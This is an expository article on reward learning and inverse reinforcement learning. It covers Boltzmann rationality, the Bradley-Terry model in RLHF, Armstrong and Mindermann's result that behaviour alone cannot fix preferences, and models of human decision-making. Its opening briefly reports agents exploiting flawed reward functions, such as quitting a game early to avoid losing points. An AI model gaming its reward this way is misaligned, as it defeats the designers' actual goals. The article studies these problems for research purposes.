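# Defining human preferences through models of how people decide

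## Background: inferring what people want from what they choose

Reward learning is a part of machine learning that estimates what a person wants from how that person behaves, so that a machine can pursue the same ends. It addresses a problem in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is, and traditionally a designer writes that function by hand. This is simple for chess, where the agent can get a point for a win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the harder examples of a household robot and a car in busy traffic, where even a careful designer would struggle to state what the function should measure. Agents also exploit flaws in hand-written reward functions. Some have learned to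 quit a game early because they would have lost points by playing on.

Most reward learning draws on demonstrations or comparisons. In a demonstration, a person or simulated agent carries out the task, and the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In a comparison, a person looks at two results and picks the better one. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* uses the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Neither poem is correct in the way a president's name is, but a reader can still prefer one. Comparisons require less of the person, because a demonstrator has to be good at the task already. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

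### Inverse reinforcement learning on six squares

A gridworld is a small simulated environment of square cells in which an agent moves one cell at a time. It is simple enough that a researcher can calculate the best behaviour exactly. In one example, the grid has two rows of three cells. A person starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the bottom right, and a rug covers the cell between them. The upper row is bare floor.

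The state is the cell where the person stands, and the actions are the moves up, down, left and right. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Here every move succeeds, though in many gridworlds a move sometimes slips sideways. The reward function subtracts 1 for each move and 3 for stepping on the rug, and adds 10 at the goal. States, actions, transitions and rewards make up a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the person got there. A policy gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state, which here means every cell.

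Reinforcement learning finds a policy from known rewards. The straight route over the rug earns 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 and the detour through the upper row earns 10 − 4 = 6, so the best policy takes the detour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead takes a Markov decision process without its reward function, along with a record of what a demonstrator did, and infers a reward function that would explain the record. In an example from the researchers Steinhardt and Evans, the demonstrator is an expert driver, the states are the positions of the car, the actions are the signals to its controls, and the unknown is what the driver was trying to achieve.

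Suppose the algorithm is given the cost of a step and the payment at the goal, but not the charge for the rug, c. The straight route earns 8 − c and the detour earns 6. If the demonstrator takes the detour, and always takes the best route, then c is at least 2. It has no upper limit, so 2, 3 and 300 all fit. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. If every reward is unknown, the set even includes the function that is zero everywhere, which makes all routes equally good.

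### A chooser who usually takes the better option

Real people do not always take the best route, and if the algorithm assumes that they do, a single careless step can rule out the right answer. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / Σ exp(β·V(b)), where the sum runs over all the available options b.

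V(a) is the value of option a. For a move in a gridworld, this is the immediate reward plus the best total reward available afterwards. The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the person chooses the better option. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%, at β = 1, and 20.1 / (20.1 + 1), or 95%, at β = 3. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing the better option approaches 100%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the values, so they are the same for the detour worth 6 and the rug route worth 5.

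If β doubles and every reward halves, the gap of 1 becomes 0.5, but the exponent β × gap and every probability in the model stay the same. The model therefore predicts the same choices for someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly as for someone who cares half as much but chooses twice as reliably. This is harmless for ranking options, and many researchers set β to 1 and let the scale of the rewards reflect both. It matters more when an algorithm pools data from people who differ in how carefully they choose, because some people's choices should then count for more.

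Suppose the algorithm starts with even odds between a rug charge of 3 and a rug charge of 1. The detour is better by 1 under the higher charge and worse by 1 under the lower, so each detour multiplies the odds in favour of the higher charge by exp(β). One detour at β = 3 therefore raises the probability of the higher charge to 95%, the same as three detours at β = 1. An algorithm that assumes too high a β will draw strong conclusions from a single mistaken choice.

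*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most Bayesian IRL methods still require the designer to supply β. Its experiments trained the algorithm on each of four simulated gridworld demonstrators, ranging from random to optimal, under all four values of β. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality appeared to do less damage than overestimating it, as the arithmetic above would suggest, although the effect also depended on the amount of data.

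At least two arguments support using an exponential rather than some other increasing function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming as little as possible about a person who, on average, gets within some fixed distance of the best reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from a consistency condition. If the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference between their values, then adding differences must multiply ratios, because the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. Among functions that increase with the difference, only an exponential has this property.

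The condition causes a problem when options are similar, as the grid shows. If the rug charge drops to 2, both routes are worth 6 and the person goes around the rug half the time. Adding a third row below creates a second detour of the same length. The formula then gives the three routes equal probability, so the person avoids the rug two-thirds of the time, even though their feelings about rugs haven't changed. Pitis accepts that the condition fails for similar or redundant options, and offers it as a standard for designing agents, not as a description of people.

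For a comparison between two results A and B, the formula reduces to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is the usual model of comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements of pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, so that the formula reproduces those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Lambert observes that papers on RLHF seldom mention IRL, although the two problems are close. A developer who ranks chatbot answers by fitted scores and a roboticist who infers a penalty for the rug both make the same assumptions about how people choose.

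### Many kinds of behaviour, one kind of chooser

Jeon and colleagues extended that picture well beyond demonstrations and comparisons. They call behaviour a reward-rational choice if a Boltzmann chooser could have produced it by picking from some set of options, which may be implicit. Their method requires specifying the options the person could have taken and a "grounding" that translates each option into robot behaviour. The grounding is needed because a reward function scores behaviour such as a route across a room, and can't directly score a sentence or a button press.

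| What the person does | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | The two routes | Itself |
| Demonstrates a route | Every possible route | Itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or leave it alone | The robot stopping where it is, or finishing its route |
| Says "avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of the routes that fit the instruction |
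| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward, or punish | The route the robot took, or the one the person expected |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every condition the room could be in | An even mix of the past behaviour that leads to that condition |

Taken literally, pressing a robot's off switch only stops the robot, but an algorithm that treats the press as a choice can also infer that the person preferred a robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. The algorithm can then use that evidence in other rooms and other tasks. It can also learn more from instructions by treating them as choices. A robot that never moves has obeyed "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay put could have said so, so the formula gives that reading a lower probability.

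Every row of the table gives a probability of the same form, so an algorithm can multiply these probabilities and learn from all the kinds of feedback at once. It can also work out which kind to request next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulated environments, demonstrations were the most informative early on, while the estimate was still rough, and comparisons were the most informative later.

The formalism can be wrong about which options the person considered. If they never noticed the off switch, leaving it alone doesn't show that they approved of the robot's route. A deeper limit is that it widens what counts as a choice without changing the model of how people choose. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists the three standard assumptions in IRL about how wants produce behaviour (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the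 related causal entropy maximisation) and concludes that all three amount to assuming that people are optimal apart from noise.

### Two things a preference could be

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. This is an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found this tendency in academic and everyday tasks, but not in people's predictions of how long others would take. In their best-known case, students writing a final-year thesis predicted on average that they would take 33.9 days, or 48.6 in the worst case, but took an average of 55.5 (Academy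 4SC, *Planning Fallacy*).

Suppose an algorithm observes such a student over ten papers. Each time, the student could start early enough to finish or start too late, and nine times out of ten the student starts too late. Under Boltzmann rationality, a 90% choice rate requires β × gap = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the gap is the difference in value between the two options. At β = 1, the late start is therefore worth 2.2 more to the student than the early one. A different positive β would change the size of the gap, but the late start would still have the higher value, because the model assigns the higher value to whichever of two options a person picks more than half the time. The model allows frequent mistakes, but it can't represent a student who makes the wrong choice most of the time. Ten more papers with the same pattern would only strengthen the algorithm's conclusion that the student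 prefers to miss deadlines.

Language model training can run into the same problem. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated human judgements that favoured an answer reflecting a cognitive bias over the sound answer three times out of four. At β = 1, the formula fits such judgements by scoring biased answers about 1.1 higher than sound ones. The researchers kept the formula but lowered β for each comparison that a second language model flagged as probably biased. Models trained this way picked sound answers more often than models trained without the change. The improvement came from information outside the choices, namely the second model's assessments of which judgements were errors, which the researchers had corrected using 20 labelled examples of each bias.

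The alternative is to model how the student reaches the decision. The student wants to finish on time, believes that the paper will take two weeks, and picks a start date that would be fine if the belief were true. This account has a reward function, which represents the wish to finish on time, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and here contains the false belief. The planner now explains the late starts, so the reward function doesn't have to. An assistant built on this account would warn the student that papers take longer than two weeks, while one built on the Boltzmann reading would have no reason to.

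"Preference" can mean two things. Under what may be called the near-optimal definition, a person's preference is whatever reward function makes their choices look nearly optimal. Under the component definition, it is one part of a model of how the person decides, and their choices also depend on other parts, such as beliefs, foresight and habits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) moves slightly from the first definition towards the second. Its simulated person still chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but uses a running estimate of the rewards that only gradually approaches the true ones, so an early choice may reflect a mistaken estimate.

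Steinhardt and Evans calculated how much the two definitions can differ on the same data. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only for noise in her choices assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she does the work on the final day, the estimate returns to roughly where it began, because the model can then explain her choices only as mostly noise. A model that also allows Alice to overweight the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

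The near-optimal definition is still defensible because it needs only one extra number and, as the alignment researcher Christiano grants, has been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He objects to using it for machines that should do better than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of the student predicts missed deadlines, and a machine that imitates it will miss them too. To improve on the student, the machine needs an account of which parts of the behaviour are errors to drop, and Christiano calls this account "the main affair".

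The component definition is harder to apply because someone has to specify the other components, and getting them wrong can be worse than treating mistakes as plain noise. Shah and colleagues imagine an algorithm that attributes the student's late nights to a strong preference for immediate reward. It might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can do it again. The student's behaviour cannot rule this out, because a fondness for late nights and a bad forecast can lead to the same late start.

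## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the doubt about the late-starting student arises for any behaviour. The paper models a person as a planner p and a reward function R, with p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The planner includes all the person's biases, blind spots and miscalculations. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the person if it produces exactly π, and an algorithm that infers the person's preferences has to choose among the compatible pairs.

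They also give the algorithm the person's whole policy at the outset, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The algorithm can therefore already predict the person perfectly, and further observation would add nothing. If the reward function is still undetermined, a lack of data is not the cause.

### Four explanations of a walk down a corridor

Suppose a person in a corridor of three cells can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves them where they are. This person always steps right, whichever cell they are in. A robot wheelchair then carries them, starting from the middle cell, and plans flawlessly for whatever reward function it has inferred. Here are four pairs it might have inferred.

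| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What the wheelchair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Picks the moves with the highest total reward | 1 for each turn that ends in the right-hand cell, otherwise 0 | Drives right and stays there |
| Reversed | Picks the moves with the lowest total reward | −1 for each turn that ends in the right-hand cell, otherwise 0 | Drives left and never enters the right-hand cell |
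| Indifferent | Steps right whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere | Anything, since all moves are equally good |
| Copying | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move the person would make in that cell, 0 for any other | Drives right, because the person would |

All four pairs predict every one of the person's steps correctly. The straightforward and copying pairs also lead to the same driving, until the wheelchair can do something the person can't. For example, suppose the wheelchair starts at the left-hand end and has a fast gear that crosses two cells in one turn. Under the straightforward reward, it uses the gear because it arrives a turn sooner. Under the copying reward, it moves one cell at a time, because the person never makes a two-cell move and so using the gear brings no reward. A copying reward for the student would likewise favour late starts.

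Nobody would believe the reversed pair as psychology, but more ordinary explanations also fit the behaviour. For example, the person may want to be at the left-hand end but misremember which end is which. By Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, so an explanation of this kind always exists. The proof is to choose a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Also, by the same theorem, for any planner that can produce the behaviour, some reward function makes it do so.

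The same point holds in terms of probability. To judge how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function, an algorithm has to average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p.

The left-hand side cannot be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, which is that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

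An earlier post by Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The outsider may have overridden what the agent wanted, as coercive brain surgery would. The switch may instead have freed the agent from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation, so that only the later presses reflect what it wants, or it may have changed which button the agent enjoys. The agent's complete behaviour is the same in all three cases, but someone who wanted to help it would have to know which one was real.

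### How much a wrong choice can cost

Regret measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available behaviour under a given reward function. Suppose the wheelchair has four turns, starting from the middle cell, and cannot determine which of two opposite reward functions is right. One gives 1 point for each turn that ends in the right-hand cell, and the other gives 1 point for each turn that ends anywhere else. The best possible score is 4 under either. If the wheelchair ends k of its turns in the right-hand cell, it scores k under one and 4 − k under the other, so its regrets are 4 − k and k. The larger regret is smallest when the wheelchair splits its turns evenly, and even then it is 2, half of the worst possible regret of 4.

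Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used this pairing of each reward function with its opposite to prove the general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They showed that if a robot's reward signal may be wrong in any way, then whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst-case regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, in which a robot that must allow for a rich enough set of reward functions risks losing at least half of the attainable value.

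These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing every reward function, or a very wide range of them. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since a signal that can be wrong in every possible way has no connection to the truth. They take it as a reason to state exactly how the signal relates to the truth. Likewise, inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires stating exactly how the two are related.

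### What more environments can fix

Researchers already knew that IRL leaves reward functions undetermined, but the older ambiguities are milder. Doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them is harmless because the ranking of options stays the same. Observing the person in too few environments creates a more serious ambiguity, as with the rug whose penalty could have been 2 or 300.

Rawat and Rust's survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shows how easily a wrong reward function can fit. For a Boltzmann chooser, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it always gives a perfect fit. For the student who starts late nine times in ten, this gives about −0.1 for a late start and −2.3 for an early one. The gap is 2.2, the same as the Boltzmann estimate at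 β = 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes a related point about maximum-entropy models, which include the Boltzmann model. They can explain any policy that gives every action some chance, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the person decides as the model assumes. If the person decides differently, the inferred reward may not be their own.

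Changing the environment can rule out some of the wrong answers. Suppose the person in the corridor steers the wheelchair with a joystick. Someone who wants to be at the right-hand end then looks just like someone who enjoys pushing the joystick right. If the wiring is then reversed so that pushing right drives the wheelchair left, the first person will start pushing left, while the second will keep pushing right. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if moves have sufficiently different effects in them.

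That proof assumes that the observer already knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Without this assumption, the reversed pair still fits the person's behaviour after the rewiring, because a reward-minimiser with a penalty on the right-hand cell would also start pushing left. It fits in every other environment too, since minimising −R and maximising R always lead to the same moves. The indifferent planner can also be made to fit by listing what the person does in each new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat ambiguity about the planner as a third, worse kind, because observing the person in more tasks need not remove it.

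### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists also face endless explanations that fit their data, and they choose among them using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler one. To test whether the razor also rules out the strange pairs in the table, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

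Start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy π, and that takes one short instruction. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair, one that fits the behaviour without explaining it:

- For the indifferent pair, write a planner that ignores its input and runs π, and set the reward to 0.
- For the copying pair, write a reward function that runs π and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
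- For the negative of the copying pair, put a minus sign in front of both parts.

Each of these is longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most a fixed number of instructions, however complex the person is. If describing someone's behaviour took a billion bits, a few hundred more for these instructions would barely change the total.

The same sign reversal works on any pair of planner and reward, including the one we would regard as correct. Let the planner −p be defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R), which is the original policy. So if there is a good account of the student as someone who wants to finish on time but forecasts badly, there is another of almost the same length in which every reward has the opposite sign. A machine that maximised those reversed rewards would work to make the student late.

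Beyond what they prove, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that matches human judgements about what is a want and what is a mistake, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. One is that human biases are very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the sizes of such effects.

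This is weaker than it looks, because any program that predicts the person must reproduce the same quantities. The reasonable pair could be longer because it also contains information about how much of each choice is error. The degenerate pairs contain hardly any of this information. Under the indifferent and copying pairs, the person never falls short, and under the negative of the copying pair, they fall short by the same amount at every step.

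Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this additional information doesn't follow from the behaviour, since people disagree about what that information is. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same conduct in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This evidence makes the conjecture plausible, but there might still be a short route from behaviour to the reasonable pair that no one has found.

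Suppose the reasonable pair is the shortest way of generating the person's behaviour. A search for the shortest pair would then find it, and the sign-flipped pair would be only slightly longer. The usual way of turning program length into probability halves the odds for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits would make the reasonable pair about a thousand times as likely as the sign-flipped one. But the size of the difference, and even which pair is shorter, depends on details such as whether the programming language has a shorter command for "maximise" than for "minimise", and no observation of the person could change either.

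### Objections to the Occam's razor result

The result depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the program for the reasonable pair is the character 0 and the programs for all other pairs are enormously long. They therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or flipping both signs, can be written as short programs. Any language a programmer would actually use meets this condition. A language with built-in terms for wanting and for making a mistake might rank the pairs differently, but its designer would first have to decide what counts as a mistake.

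Kolmogorov complexity is also an idealisation. In a note to Armstrong's post, Shah says the proof doesn't clearly extend to regularisation, the penalties on complexity that machine learning uses in practice, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too. He described some experimental evidence to the interviewer Filan. When his group trained a network to fit behaviour by learning planner and reward together, with no further assumptions, maximising the learned reward earned about zero on average. The later section on learning the decision process from data covers what happened when they added assumptions.

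A better objection is that explanations made of separate parts often describe behaviour more compactly. Suppose a coffee machine can be in any of the three cells. Listing the person's move for each position of the person and the machine takes nine entries, while "step towards the coffee" covers them all. The difference in length grows quickly with more cells. Any short description of the behaviour will then contain something that looks like a goal, and a search for short programs ought to find it.

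Compression may well reveal the parts of a decision, including the goal, but someone still has to say which part is the want and label it as the reward. The indifferent planner can run the same short program, with "step towards the coffee" inside it, while its reward function stays at zero. Whether the parts of a real decision match what people call wants and beliefs is an empirical question, which the next section examines by looking inside the decision algorithm.

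Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can still lead a machine to act differently, because it acts on the reward function and not on the prediction. A sceptic could object that the argument proves too much, since one could also describe the universe as a blank beginning plus a single law that lists everything that ever happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes exactly the same predictions. No data will ever separate the two, but a physicist can predict equally well with either. *preferences as an instinctive stance* also distinguishes treating people as agents in order to predict them, as the philosopher Dennett describes, from doing so in order to find out what they want and provide it.

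### The assumptions people share

People infer what others want all the time. Anyone who sees a stranger pushing at a door marked "pull" concludes that the stranger wants to get through, not that the stranger enjoys pushing doors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so if people agree about who wants what, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

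Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions. What the student says about deadlines is part of the student's policy, so every pair of preferences and decision model that fits the policy also predicts those words. To treat the words as evidence of what the student wants, an observer has to assume that people usually report their wants truthfully.

A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that a machine might need only a few obvious assumptions of this kind. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves, that is already a reason to reject the reversed and indifferent pairs. Armstrong answered that it is easy to rule out any particular reward function, but that a great many others remain, including many simpler than the right one. He thought that a designer who had excluded them all would have written the right reward function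 by hand.

The corridor example suggests that each is partly right. If we assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want, we can rule out the reversed pair. But that assumption doesn't tell us whether the student misjudges the work or likes late nights, because both explanations describe a fairly competent person. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still accepts the general result, and concludes that methods using behaviour alone inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour.

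### What uncertain decisions reveal

With suitable assumptions, some kinds of behaviour are much more informative than others. An official's decision about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test reveals a good deal about how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement. The same decision reveals nothing if the traveller has a negative test that is certain to be right, because nobody would quarantine that traveller. Laidlaw and Russell showed this in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) for inverse decision theory, which uses a person's yes-or-no decisions to infer how they weigh different errors.

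The running example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating. Treating has the lower expected loss whenever q is greater than c. A doctor with c = 0.1, who regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment, therefore treats everyone whose chance is above 10%.

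An observer who knows the patients' chances can find c by looking for where the doctor's decisions switch. If the doctor sends home a patient at 8% and treats one at 12%, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. If the patients' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 185 decisions are enough to place c within 0.02 with 95% confidence, according to Laidlaw and Russell's formula. But if every patient had a conclusive test result, every q would be 0 or 1 and all values of c would lead to the same decisions, so no amount of data would reveal c.

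The method tolerates some irrationality. The observer can still recover c if the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. This can work even if the observer doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, though this requires an extra technical condition and many more decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell still assume that the doctor chooses the rule with the lowest expected cost, given the information the doctor considers. They also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes the reversed pair. They show that if the doctor may instead follow any rule whose expected cost is within a small margin of the lowest, even unlimited data won't identify c.

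A doctor might think the two errors equally bad but overestimate small risks, so that a 10% chance feels like 50%. This doctor would also treat everyone above 10%, and the method would wrongly imply that they regard a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as the other error. An assistant ought to correct this doctor's estimates, but a doctor who really has c = 0.1 needs no correction. The two doctors have identical treatment records, but the estimates they made before deciding differ.

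## Preferences as parts of the decision algorithm

The two emergency doctors treat the same patients, but one of them dreads a missed heart attack and the other misjudges small risks. A definition of preference that distinguishes them has to refer to how they decide. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argued for such a definition by criticising the usual one in economics, where a preference is a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and returns the person's choice between two or more options. The function is a black box, which lets economists model behaviour without knowing the reasons behind it.

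Sotala objects that the reasons behind a choice often matter. In the "Less Is More" test, a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and then gets the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the larger tray even though they understand the rule, so a choice function would imply that they prefer two treats to five. A drug addict can want a drug and also want to be rid of the craving, but the choice function includes only the desire that wins. Brain research also distinguishes wanting, which is close to craving, from liking, which is close to enjoyment. Some interventions suppress one without affecting the other, so people can want things they don't enjoy.

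The reasons behind preferences also matter in new situations. American law once gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change made sense because landowners lost little and air travel became possible. Someone who knew only that people favoured unlimited ownership, but not why, could not have worked out that the change made sense.

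Sotala's own definition uses the distinction in reinforcement learning between the reward of a state and its value, which also counts the rewards the agent can expect later. On this account, people form concepts that group situations in which they have received rewards, and they attach good or bad feelings to those concepts. A person's values are the concepts with feelings attached. After being assaulted on a particular street, for example, someone may feel afraid at the thought of walking there. Similarly, a reinforcement learning agent lowers the value of states that lead to a bad one.

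Sotala admits that the definition has gaps. It favours liking over wanting mainly because of intuition, and it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It can represent the addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it doesn't fully explain why the addict keeps taking the drug. That conflict was one of the main reasons for rejecting the choice function.

### Winning and losing at poker

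Armstrong tried to locate preferences more precisely by writing a decision as a program. In the example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and everyone else has folded. She holds four tens, which lose only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She can call, and both players will show their cards, or she can fold and let Bob take the pot. She may want the money, or she may care more about taking Bob home and think he will be more receptive if he wins.

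Alice estimates her chance of winning as

P_win = a·h1 + (1 − a)·h2.

Here h1 is the chance that Alice's cards beat a random hand, h2 is an estimate from Bob's behaviour, and a is the weight she gives to the cards. Suppose h1 is 0.9 and h2 is 0.2. Alice calls when P_win is above 0.5 if she wants to win, and when it is below 0.5 if she wants to lose.

| What Alice relies on | P_win | Action if she wants to win | Action if she wants to lose |
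|---|---|---|---|
| Her cards (a = 1) | 0.9 | Call | Fold |
| Bob's behaviour (a = 0) | 0.2 | Fold | Call |

Alice calls if she trusts her cards and wants to win, or if she trusts her reading of Bob and wants to lose. She folds if she trusts her cards and wants to lose, or if she trusts her reading of Bob and wants to win. Each action can therefore come from opposite wants combined with opposite beliefs.

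Watching more hands would distinguish these four programs. If Bob looked nervous and both estimates were 0.9, Alice would call if she wanted to win and fold if she wanted to lose, whichever estimate she relied on. But the observer should also consider other beliefs Alice might hold. If she thinks Bob's nervousness is an act, h2 drops back to 0.2, and again she might call to lose. Asking her may not help either, because people have strong motives to mislead others about both poker and attraction.

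Even the complete program leaves some doubt, because the table relies on a description of what h2 means. The meaning of h1 is fairly clear, since it rises and falls with the quality of Alice's cards. But the program shows only that h2 varies with how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, a value of 0.2 might go with a hand she expects to win. The program would still fold at 0.2, but it would then be folding in order to lose.

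Some further facts would support the original reading of h2 as an estimate of Alice's chance of winning. For example, after Bob looks confident and turns out to have a strong hand, h2 might give a lower value for the same behaviour. Or h2 might also depend on Alice's cards, rising when they are better.

### Black boxes, white boxes and labels

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's inputs and outputs, and complete black-box knowledge is the same as knowing its policy. White-box knowledge covers the agent's algorithm, including its modules and how they connect. Structured white-box knowledge adds correct labels for what the modules do, such as "belief" or "preference".

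Black-box knowledge doesn't determine the algorithm, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. The simplest way to change an algorithm without changing its outputs is to add a calculation whose result the agent never uses. A less trivial example comes from physics, where matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two very different formulations of quantum theory, turned out to be equivalent. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide at this step because it eliminates useless calculations.

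Simplicity helps much less with choosing the labels. Suppose an agent has a belief module and a preference module, which both receive observations and feed a third module that selects actions. Swapping the labels "belief" and "preference" leaves the diagram unchanged. We could also shrink both modules to wires that pass observations straight through, and count everything else as action selection. This is the indifferent pair from the corridor again, and simplicity still favours it.

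Structural assumptions narrow the choice. This is Armstrong's broader term for normative assumptions that can also concern beliefs and other parts of the agent. One such assumption is that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. In Alice's program, h1 and h2 change with every hand, while the direction of the inequality might stay the same all evening, so under this assumption we would correctly look to that direction for what she wants. But the assumption isn't enough by itself, because the weight a might also stay the same all evening, and it reflects how much she trusts her reading of Bob, which is a belief.

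With people, an observer can add many more assumptions. For instance, a sudden change in what someone wants tends to come with a personal crisis, and a red face and shouting indicate anger. Each assumption rules out some labellings, and Armstrong hopes to describe preferences so richly that only a real preference fits the description. But people have to supply the assumptions, because observation can reveal at most the unlabelled algorithm.

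### When a bad model still counts as a model

In the poker case, an estimate that improves with experience deserves its label. But people also have beliefs that stay wrong for years, and Armstrong uses the word game Codenames to ask when a part that works badly still deserves the label. The words "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice" are left on the table. Bob knows which one Alice has to pick, and gives the clue "aquatic". Alice's program contains a map of how closely Bob associates words with one another, and it picks the word nearest to the clue. The map wrongly puts "New York", a coastal city, nearest to "aquatic", so Alice misses "Dolphin". Suppose also that the map gets worse with every round she plays.

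Alice could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or trying to lose with a good one. If the map is all there is, an observer could reasonably rename it "the opposite of Bob's associations" and conclude that she is losing on purpose. But if the map belongs to a larger model of Bob, which Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about him, and it clearly works as a map of word associations in other contexts, it makes more sense to conclude that she is trying to understand Bob and failing.

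On this view, a part's connections to the rest of the mind can justify its label even if the part is inaccurate. The late-starting student's two-week estimate is always wrong, but it still counts as a belief about how long the paper will take if the student also relies on it when booking a holiday or promising a supervisor a draft.

Applying this test to a person would require seeing those connections. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* equates studying the planner's internal structure with looking inside individual brains. Armstrong suggests that brain scans could help somewhat, because they show how the brain handles particular concepts and images. But they reveal much less than a program with named variables would, so most of the evidence Armstrong proposes to use is less direct.

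### Model fragments and partial preferences

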